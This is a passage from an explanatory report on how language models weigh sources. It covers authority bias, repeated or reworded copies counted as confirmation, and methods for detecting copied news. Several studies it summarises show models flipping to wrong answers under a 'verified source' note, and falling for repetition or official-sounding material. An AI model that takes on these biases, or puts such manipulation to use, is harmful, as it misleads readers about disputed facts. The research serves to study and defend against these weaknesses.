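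Examining the content of each page catches more than a blocklist does, but it is harder. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey et al., 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model did better but still made many errors, and smaller models often misclassified pages about a narrative as endorsing it. A developer who filtered training data with one of the smaller models could easily delete articles that debunk a claim along with those that spread it.

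## Which sources models believe when sources disagree

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether the man in Eastmere reached for a weapon. The software retrieves the Courier's reprint of the police account and a social media post in which the shopkeeper says the man raised one hand. The model can report both accounts and name who gave each, decline to answer, or state one account as fact. If it states one as fact, its choice may depend on the names attached to the texts as well as their content.

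In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the names. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The tables in each pair described the same fictional subject, such as a person, building or event, but differed in one detail. One pair gave different dates of birth for Sarah Kim, a business owner. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

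Because the facts were invented, a model couldn't know the answer from its training. The sources were invented too, since a model may associate a real newspaper with a political side or a famous scandal. They were government bodies, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"; newspapers, such as the "Melvidra News Press"; private individuals, such as "Matthew Chen"; and social media users, such as "@GrantedMortal7505". Many models favour the first or second answer regardless of its content, so every pair appeared in both orders.

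### Measuring the effect of a name

Schuster and colleagues compared each model's answer with and without the source names. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1. The source preference (SP) is then

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose that when no sources are named, a model gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.36, with the rest going to other tokens. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives A 0.44/0.80, or 0.55. If naming a civil registry above table A and a social media user above table B raises A's share to 0.70, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. With the tables in the other order, the share for the registry's answer might rise from 0.45 to 0.56, a preference of 11 points, which makes the average 13 points.

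The subtraction removes any bias towards answering "A" or towards one of the dates. Here, a model "prefers" a source only in the sense that the source's name makes the model more likely to give that source's answer.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users below them. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models weren't simply favouring larger numbers.

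Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably reveal its preference. When asked directly, models mostly ranked sources as they had in the conflict test, with stronger preferences, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly preferred the source they had ranked lower in that test.

### Repeating the lower-ranked source

The models' ranking of sources broke down when the lower-ranked answer appeared twice. The researchers set one government table against social media sources in three ways and measured how far the models' preference shifted from its level in the one-against-one test.

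| Social media side | Average change in preference |
| --- | --- |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.04 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.90 points |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6.17 points |

Every model favoured the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. The models still favoured the government's answer when the table appeared only once but carried two names.

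The result for a single user is plainly an error, since a person who repeats a claim provides no new evidence. The small effect of adding a second user's name is harder to judge, because the tables didn't show whether the two users had gathered their information separately.

Source laundering could therefore help the police account in Eastmere. If the three papers cut "police said", the account becomes a newspaper claim, which ranks slightly below a government one. But it appears three times, while the shopkeeper's account appears in only one post. If models treat articles as they treated the tables, the repetition would outweigh the lower rank. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that copied news reports had a similar effect on some models.

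The test's format limits what it can show about chatbots, because it used English tables and one-letter answers and gave the models no chance to reason step by step. To check whether the ranking appeared only because the models had to choose, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which is arguably the right answer when two equally plausible tables disagree. With sources named, nine of the 13 models still gave that option an average probability of about 12 percent or less, and 11 produced the same ranking as before. No version of the test let a model report both claims and attribute them.

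### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues first instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. The study doesn't establish why the others didn't. One plausible reason is that an instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it has to counteract whatever in them makes repeated text more persuasive.

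They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, which means that they continued its training on a narrow task. A frozen copy of the original model served as the "teacher", and a copy with some trainable parameters was the "student". Each training example came in a plain version and a version that repeated one table. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, had two parts:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

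D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives the answers probabilities p and the student gives them q, then D = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are the same.

Suppose the teacher and the student both give the government's answer a probability of 0.7 on the plain version. The first part of the loss, which keeps the original preferences in place, is then zero. The second part penalises any change that repetition causes. If the student's probability falls to 0.4 when the other table appears twice, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. Training reduces this divergence by moving the student's probability back towards 0.7.

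The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. When a government table conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model's ordinary preference for the government fell less, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the government table conflicted with one from a social media user, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The fine-tuned model was also instructed to assess credibility in these tests, so the training alone may not account for all of the improvement.

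This is a promising result for one small model on one type of question. In the test, software could have deleted the duplicate table. Real copies are harder to find because editors and models reword them, and deleting every matching claim could also remove an independent source. The training doesn't teach a model to tell copies from independent reports. It taught the student model to keep the teacher's ranking however many copies there were, so the student would also keep any mistakes in that ranking. The fine-tuned model also gave less weight to two different users who agreed, who might have been independent.

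### Reputations of real news outlets

Models also have preferences among real newspapers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from across the political spectrum. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more strongly when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably with the names. Small models had weaker preferences.

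Some of these preferences make sense. When asked to recommend reading for a seminar, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine in 96 percent of comparisons if the paper was about health, but in 19 percent if it was about computer vision. Other preferences depend on superficial features of a name, so an impostor with a convincing name could exploit them. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53 percent when given the account name @apfactcheck.

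Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at citations instead. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event, and asked for an answer with citations. If L and R are the numbers of citations to each side, their index is

CPI = 100 × (L − R) / (L + R)

The index ranged from 4.97 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 10.64 for the larger. At 10.64, about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one, a consistent but moderate tilt. Conventional search methods showed little or no tilt on the same articles.

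The outlets' names explain most of the tilt. Removing them reduced it substantially, and swapping them almost fully reversed it. GPT-4o could correctly classify an article as left- or right-leaning only 64 percent of the time from the text, but almost always from the outlet's name alone. Citations in live search systems lean left too, according to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), though they also depend on what the search engine finds.

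Neither experiment compared the accuracy of the articles, so the favoured outlets' advantage may partly reflect better reporting. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable in themselves.

Instructions again did little good. Telling models not to favour any outlet barely changed their choices in the AllSides test and sometimes strengthened the preference. In the citation test, asking for unbiased answers made the tilt worse in nearly all cases. Removing the outlets' names reduces political bias more effectively, but Dai and colleagues reject it because names help distinguish reputable journalism from unverified claims. Without the names, a chatbot also couldn't tell its readers where a claim came from.

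### Authority in written answers and live searches

Newer tests without a forced choice also find that authority matters. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, answer trivia questions in their own words. The researchers then repeated the questions with a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to the wrong answer on 45 to 88 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly.

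In the trivia test, the note never said who the source was or how anyone had verified the answer. More authoritative wording generally misled the five open-weight models more often. A similar risk arises when a news report changes "police said" to "police confirmed", though the test didn't include news.

Official-sounding sources also mislead systems that search the web and write research reports. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that such systems adopted false conclusions in 61.0 percent of cases when the source had high authority and 46.2 percent when it had low authority. Presentation made a larger difference, with rates of 61.0 percent for material laid out like a research paper and 37.5 percent for posts. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that attributing clearly false claims to the World Health Organization moved four models slightly towards accepting them, but attributing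 absolutist claims to it moved all four away from accepting them.

The most realistic test covers shopping, hotels and academic papers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents (models that carry out a task in several steps) search the web and select results. They looked at cases where an agent selected only one of two items, and one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the typical agent chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2 percent of the time. Changing only the site's name on an item also changed how often agents selected it.

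Song and colleagues also found that models learned to prefer a source when they were trained on examples in which that source usually had the better item. A preference for government sources could arise the same way, if official bodies are usually right about the matters on which training text cites them. Relying on an official body's name would then be useful for checking a date of birth, but risky when judging accounts of a disputed shooting.

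### When to trust an official source

Preferring a government source can be reasonable. A civil registry should be a more reliable source for Sarah Kim's date of birth than a social media user. Schuster and colleagues matched their invented agencies to the subjects of the questions, so part of the high ranking for government may be justified. Their test doesn't show that a model would favour a police force's account of a shooting by one of its officers over a witness's account.

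The researchers say that no ranking suits every context. They regard trust in institutions as generally good, but warn that interest groups can capture institutions and that official accounts can drown out marginalised people who know better. Distrusting every official source would be worse in other ways, since anyone can open several social media accounts and repeat a false claim. For political questions, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) favours citing more primary sources when a question has a definite answer, and adding secondary sources when the primary source's reliability is in doubt.

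American evidence law makes a similar distinction. Courts normally restrict hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records, including records of what officials observed under a legal duty to report. In criminal cases, this exception doesn't cover what law enforcement officers observed. A Senate committee considered such observations less reliable because of "the adversarial nature of the confrontation between the police and the defendant" (quoted in *§ 33.12 Public Records*). One court also reasoned that police reports are likely to end up in litigation, according to UNC School of Government's *Evidence Rule 803(8) and the Admissibility of Police Reports*.

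Routine police records are different. UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts* cites North Carolina cases in which courts admitted an arrest photo, booking information and records of who had handled evidence. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could rely on the Eastmere police for the time of the emergency call, but should treat the claim about the weapon as one side's account.

The parallel is limited because Congress was also concerned about a defendant's right to confront witnesses, which has no equivalent in a chatbot's answer, and because the exclusion doesn't apply to civil cases. Still, it is more useful to ask what a statement is about and whether whoever made it has a stake in it than to apply a fixed ranking of sources.

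Models can weigh a source's trustworthiness and incentives in simple cases. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on short scenarios in which people of varying trustworthiness recommended something and stood to gain varying amounts. It compared the language models' judgements with those of a mathematical model of a rational listener. For four leading language models of the time, the correlation averaged between 0.79 and 0.91. When three of those models judged products from 300 real YouTube sponsorship segments, the correlation fell below 0.2. Asking them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation, but only to 0.31 at most.

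Current models may do better, but a police release is harder to judge than a sponsored video in one respect, because it needn't disclose that the force has an interest in the outcome. The model has to infer that because the police are describing their own officer's conduct. If the Courier has cut "police said", even a model that is good at judging motives may fail to identify whose motives to consider. If the Courier has kept those words, the model can answer that police said the man reached for a weapon and that a shopkeeper who watched said he raised one hand.

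## Why copies are counted as separate confirmation

A reader who finds three links under the claim about the weapon may count them as three reasons to believe it. Whether that is right depends on how the three papers got their information, and probability theory can quantify the difference this makes.

### What a copy adds

Suppose someone who has read nothing about the Eastmere shooting gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the man reached for a weapon. Suppose also that a report making this claim is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so the report's likelihood ratio is 3.

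Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. We multiply these odds by each report's likelihood ratio, then convert the result back to a probability by dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds.

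| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One report | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Three independent reports | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 0.87 |
| One report and two copies of it | 0.25 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.43 |

The Herald would have printed the agency's article whether or not the man reached for anything, so its copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Someone who treats the three papers as independent becomes nearly certain when the evidence should leave them slightly doubtful.

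The figures of 0.2 and 3 are invented, and a reader with more faith in the police would choose higher ones. The calculation also assumes that the independent reporters have no common cause of error and that no editor checked anything before copying. Real reports may violate either assumption. If the reporters all interviewed people who stood behind the same parked van, 0.87 is too high. If the Echo's editor rings a contact and drops stories that sound wrong, the Echo's decision to print is itself weak evidence.

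Many reports fall between these extremes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ, then k reports provide as much evidence as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.5 independent reports. Applying this loosely to the Eastmere figures gives a probability of about 0.57. Counting every source only once would discard some evidence whenever a second report adds information of its own.

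### How models respond to reprints

*Whose Facts Win?* showed that a repeated table could reverse a model's preference for a government source, but it did not compare copies with differently worded reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* made that comparison by giving four models claims about invented people, such as where Ta Tasken was born, along with one-sentence reports from invented outlets. The models had to answer "True" or "False". The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

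| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note | Three different wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1 percent of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the table measures how readily models accept reported claims, not how well they detect false ones.

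Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly treated copies as added confirmation. With three reprints instead of one report, Llama switched to "True" on 52 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither switched the other way on any claim. The note made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report as true, so copies could add little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers don't follow the arithmetic either, although it seems to have solved the problem. Three copies from one source should count as much as one report, and it accepted 64 percent of the claims when given one report. With the note, it accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It apparently treated the note as a warning against the story. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini Pro chose it for every claim with the note, which is much more sensible.

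Gemini Pro also accepted a story more often when it came in three different wordings than in three identical texts. Adding a note that the wordings were rewrites of one story cut Gemini Pro's acceptance from 100 to 36 percent, but phi4 and Flash still accepted nearly everything. If the Eastmere papers had each run the agency's article through a language model, the rewording alone could make a chatbot like Gemini Pro more likely to accept the police account.

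When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent, so Llama responded to the number of outlets, while phi4 responded to both the outlets and the repetition. Putting the names Reuters, AP and BBC News above the reports did not raise acceptance in any model. Phi4 and Gemini Pro became less likely to accept the claims when the reports under those three names had identical text.

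Software could list where each report came from instead of giving a warning. The researchers tested a table of each report's outlet and original source, without telling the models how to use it. Acceptance fell to 1 percent for Gemini Pro, 42 percent for Llama and 49 percent for Flash, but was still 88 percent for phi4. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models. Such labels may have more effect on other models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight a message received even when nothing authenticated the source.

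Acceptance did not always rise with more copies. With ten, it fell to 44 percent for Llama and to 50 percent for phi4, in phi4's case partly because the model sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer. The experiment shows that some models count copies as separate confirmation. However, none of the four models is a leading one today, and one-sentence reports lack the context of a real article, so the rates shouldn't be read as those of a current chatbot.

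### Disputed questions and simple ones

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested the effect of repetition with real web pages. The dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, and 15,058 passages from Google search results. Naphade asked four models 200 questions without any passages, then gave each model up to ten passages that contradicted its answer. The passages either came from different pages or were a GPT-4o model's rewordings of a single passage.

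Rewordings of one passage changed the answer in 70 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 percent for different passages. Rewordings had the larger effect on every model, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B, different passages had more effect when there were only one or two, and rewordings had more effect only after more passages were added.

Repetition may not explain the whole gap. An automatic rating classed three quarters of the passages in GroupQA as weak, and one published example is an entry from a bibliography. GPT-4o may have turned untidy web text into clearer arguments when rewording it. Naphade selected the different pages by the side they took and did not trace where they got their facts, so those pages may also have shared sources.

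The models changed their answers less often when they started with one passage on each side, and further rewordings soon made little difference. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to different passages than to rewordings, though some smaller models still didn't. Retrieving the shopkeeper's account of the Eastmere shooting may therefore give the reader that account and also make the model less responsive to the three reprints.

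Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found no such weakness on simpler questions. They asked small models about fictional events and gave them up to five documents, each sufficient to answer the question. Exact copies and rewordings did not significantly improve the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved correctness by 17 to 47 percent.

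These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The models in the fictional test had to find an answer that nothing contradicted, while the models in Naphade's test had to keep or abandon an answer they already had. Repetition seems to matter most when a model has to accept or reject a claim, such as the police account.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

A model may identify two reports as coming from the same source and still count them as separate confirmation. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical papers. One clinical trial often produces several papers, and registration numbers show which trial each paper belongs to.

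One of their cases concerns erenumab, a migraine drug. The researchers first gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then gave it two more papers, one a later analysis of STRIVE and the other a report of a separate trial called ARISE. When they asked which came from an independent study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE all ten times.

In a separate conversation, GPT-5.5 received the STRIVE report and the later STRIVE analysis and had to assess the evidence as a whole. It marked the second paper as independent corroboration five times out of five. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. GPT-5.5 didn't make this mistake when the added paper was an exact repeat, so it evidently recognised a duplicate text more readily than a duplicate trial. (The researchers put the same three cases to the model five times each, so the 15 errors shouldn't count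 as 15 separate findings.)

Telling GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial fixed the problem. In two later cases, it wrongly credited the second paper four times out of five without the instruction and never with it. It still credited the independent trial. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B kept making the error every time.

A second paper from the same trial can still add useful information, such as side effects or a longer follow-up, just as a second story from the Eastmere press office may add the time of the emergency call. Krishna and colleagues therefore counted an error only when the model marked the paper as independent corroboration, and not when the paper raised the model's confidence. News articles have no registration number to group them by. The closest equivalent is an agency credit, which De Telegraaf never printed.

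### People count copies too

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 American adults each. In the first, people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. There were three groups of 80:

- The "true consensus" group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and one pessimistic article.
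- The "false consensus" group read the same five articles, but the optimistic ones all cited the same expert.
- The "no consensus" group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

The false-consensus group resembled the true-consensus group. If people counted experts, it should have resembled the group that read only two articles. The table gives the differences in average rating, with Cohen's d in brackets. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

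| Topic | True above none | False above none | True above false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's economy | 15 (0.74) | 13 (0.61) | 2 (0.12) |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 (0.55) | 11 (0.50) | 1 (0.06) |
| Japan's economy, sources recalled first | 14 (0.61) | 11 (0.51) | 3 (0.17) |
| A bear at a high school | 23 (0.95) | 4 (0.17) | 19 (0.77) |

It can be reasonable to trust an expert whom four journalists cite, because each journalist may have judged the expert to be good. That reasoning was less plausible for the Swedish essays, because students had written them and could not have checked the claims, yet the result hardly changed. Inattention doesn't explain the result either, because people in every group could identify the cited sources well above chance.

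In the remaining experiment, the researchers first asked people whether they would find articles with separate sources more believable. Half said they would, a third saw no difference, and 16 percent preferred a single shared source. When they rated the articles, even the half who gave the right answer were not significantly more confident in a true consensus than in a false one. The true-consensus group was some 6 points more confident, but this comparison involved only about 80 people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

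The exception relevant to Eastmere involved articles reporting that students had seen a bear on a school campus. People largely ignored the extra articles when only one student had seen it. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can simply observe, such as economic forecasts. A bystander could see whether a man reached for a weapon, so readers might well discount three reports that all quote one police officer. But everyone in the experiment could see who the source was. If the three articles have dropped "police said", their readers don't have that information.

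Rewording may strengthen the illusion, though the evidence so far is thin. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, showed 1,200 Americans social media posts from two real disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 presidential election and one about the Covid-19 pandemic. One group saw ten posts, seven of which repeated a message word for word. A second group saw seven ChatGPT paraphrases of the message instead, and a control group saw no repeated message.

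Seeing the paraphrases raised participants' estimates of how many people agreed with the campaign's false story by 1.73 points compared with the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 3.21). Exact copies raised the estimates by 1.20 points, but the interval included zero (−0.28 to 2.68). The difference between the two was only 0.53 points and far from significant, so these results don't show that paraphrases work better than copies. Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the claims themselves. Most participants already disbelieved the claims, and Dash and colleagues note that repetition works best on statements people are unsure about.

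Exact copies made people less willing to share the campaigns' posts, while paraphrases had no significant effect on sharing. Psychologists usually explain the power of repetition by the fact that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth or wide agreement. Identical posts can spoil this effect by looking like a campaign.

### Finding copies by their wording

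If neither people nor models reliably discount copies, software could remove them first. That requires finding them. For the count behind the 18.9 percent figure, the researchers took 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019, and listed every run of five words in each article's first 2,000 characters. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

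J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The agency's and the Courier's sentences about the Eastmere shooting share two of their 12 distinct five-word runs, a similarity of about 0.17. An edited sentence like this one falls below the study's threshold of 0.6 on its own, but an article with one such sentence among twenty unchanged ones would score well above it.

Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the researchers used a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns each run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest for each article. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches over 64 repetitions with different numbers gives a good estimate of that similarity.

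The software linked 37,705 articles to a near-copy at another outlet and joined them into 12,243 "chains". Most chains contained two outlets, but 165 contained more than ten. The true share of near-copies is probably higher, because the sample held only 28 percent of the full collection and many articles' partners were missing. The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
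| --- | --- |
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated columns and other licensed material | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Republished from another outlet | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and always agreed with each other on whether one article really depended on the other. All 27 errors came from standard text such as login pages. Removing such text cut the errors to 3 of the 119 remaining pairs and left the overall figure at 18.9 percent.

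Press releases make up a small part of the table, but the table can't show how often news stories are based on them. An agency story may itself come from a release, in which case the pair counts as agency copy. If a reporter rewrites a release, too few matching runs of text remain for the copying to be detected.

The method fails when language models rewrite the articles. The researchers imitated an ordinary newspaper edit by cutting the agency credit, the first line and the last 30 percent of 200 articles, and the software linked 92 percent of the results to their originals. They then had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The software linked none of the 600 rewrites. Replacing every fifth word is enough to break every five-word run, and the models changed much more than that. The typical rewrite had a similarity of about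 0.05 to its original.

### Finding copies by their names and their errors

A rewrite usually keeps the names and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers an event separately comes back with new ones. The researchers built a second test on this difference. Software extracts the names, dates, numbers and quotations from two articles about the same subject, and calculates how many of the later article's items are new:

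novelty = items only in the later article / all items in the later article

The method treats the later article as a copy if its novelty, the share of its items that are not in the earlier article, is below 0.4. Suppose the Echo's AI rewrite of the agency story contains ten items, eight of which are in the original. Its novelty is 0.2, so it counts as a copy. The Herald's article also has ten items, but six come from its interview with the shopkeeper. Its novelty is 0.6, so it counts as a separate report.

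The test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, 90 percent of Gemini Flash's and 81 percent of Llama's. When the researchers told phi4 to add a few invented names and quotes, the test caught 74 percent of its rewrites. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs that two researchers had judged to be independent reports of the same event. Including quotations did not improve the results, so the test's accuracy comes from the names, dates and numbers. The word-weight comparison from the Dutch research on agency copy separated rewrites from independent reports about as well, which suggests that AI rewriting changes word order much more than vocabulary.

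The test does worse on ordinary journalism. It recognised only 17 percent of 63 pairs of articles from the same source, such as one agency story or one interview. Journalists who rework a release or a wire story tend to add a few names and figures, which is enough for the test to miss the shared source. The older method of comparing five-word runs did better on these pairs, because journalists often leave some long passages intact.

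Another problem is that the test applies to whole articles. It correctly counts the Herald's interview as new, but it would also count the Herald as a second source for the police claim about the weapon, which the paper took from the agency like everyone else.

Shared mistakes are another clue to copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava reasoned in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that a fact has one true value but many possible false ones. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth without contact, but they will rarely make the same mistake.

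Their method estimates the probability that one source copied from another. It needs the share of independently supplied values that are wrong (ε), the number of possible false values for each fact (n), and the share of a copier's values that it actually copies (c). Each fact on which two sources can be compared then changes the odds of copying:

| The two sources give | Odds of copying multiply by | With ε = 0.2, n = 10, c = 0.8 |
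| --- | --- | --- |
| The same true value | (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same false value | (cn + ε − cε) / ε | 40.2 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

With these illustrative settings, one shared error is stronger evidence of copying than 20 shared truths.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five databases that list where five computer scientists work. Only the first is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, adding a few mistakes, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five scientists. Detecting the copying and identifying the false values each depend on the other, so the software starts with an estimate of who copied, uses it to choose the most likely values, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

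A suspected copier keeps part of its vote, since it may have gathered some values itself. For each earlier source it may have copied, its vote is multiplied by 1 − cP, where P is the probability that it copied from that source. With P at 0.4 and c at 0.8, three agreeing sources have 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, or 2.14 in total. In the example, two sources said that one scientist worked at Google and three said the University of Washington. After discounting, Google, the correct answer, won by 1.85 votes to 1.25. This basic method got four of the five employers right, and a version that also gave more weight to accurate sources got all five.

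The Australian story about giving up alcohol, which the agency AAP exaggerated by dropping the word "many", shows how shared errors could reveal copying in news. A foreign paper that made the same exaggeration had very probably got the story from AAP, whatever its byline. But the method works best when two sources can be compared on many facts, and three short articles about one shooting offer few. It also requires knowing which claims are wrong. The claim about the weapon can't help, because its truth is what is in dispute.

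### Showing the model one report per chain

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* also measures what a model gains if software removes detectable copies. A small model learned continually from a stream of news, while a second model judged which claims the first should learn. The judge received either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each chain.

In a simulated stream, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, since most true claims had fewer than three reports. Requiring two separate chains still let in 57 percent of the copied falsehoods, because a single missed copy looked like a second source. Each falsehood had ten copies and the detector found each copy with a probability of 0.92, so the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57.

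All four models judged claims better when given only one report per chain. The share of copied falsehoods they accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. Gemini Flash improved least because it already accepted claims based on the first report.

The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them, with phi4 and Llama 3.2 as judges. The table shows the share of false claims accepted.

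| How the falsehood spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| AI rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The figures for reprints overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the same text detector to find those chains. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem, but phi4 wrote all the rewrites from only 20 original articles.

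Removing copies also led the models judging the claims to accept fewer true ones. Phi4's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points, while Llama 3.2's fell from 34 to 24 percent, a loss of nearly a third. Repetition had been leading Llama 3.2 to accept true claims as well as false ones. A newsroom or chatbot company that removes copies can therefore expect some accurate stories to look less certain, which is the correct result if only one source supported them.

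Removing copies made almost no difference when two outlets agreed on a falsehood without copying each other. Phi4 accepted 62 percent of such claims before and 61 percent after. If the Herald and the Echo each telephoned the police press officer, their articles would likewise share a source but differ in wording, quotations and perhaps details, so both detectors would probably treat them as independent. The best clue to the shared source would be the words "police said" in each article.

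## What chatbots and AI search cite for news

A chatbot chooses its links over several steps of searching, selecting and writing, and any of these steps can introduce a page that a careful reader would not have chosen. AI search features such as Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work in much the same way.

### How an answer gets its links

A chatbot's search engine can return only pages in its index. If the Herald blocks AI companies from its site, its interview with the shopkeeper won't come up, but the free police release can. According to *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, AI tools favour outlets that AI companies pay, use others without payment, and leave out those that block access. IPPR found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC.

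Next, the software chooses among the results. The agency's story about Eastmere may be available in almost identical words from the agency, the Courier and a portal such as Yahoo News. The choice can depend on a site's popularity or on how easily a program can read the page, neither of which indicates who did the reporting.

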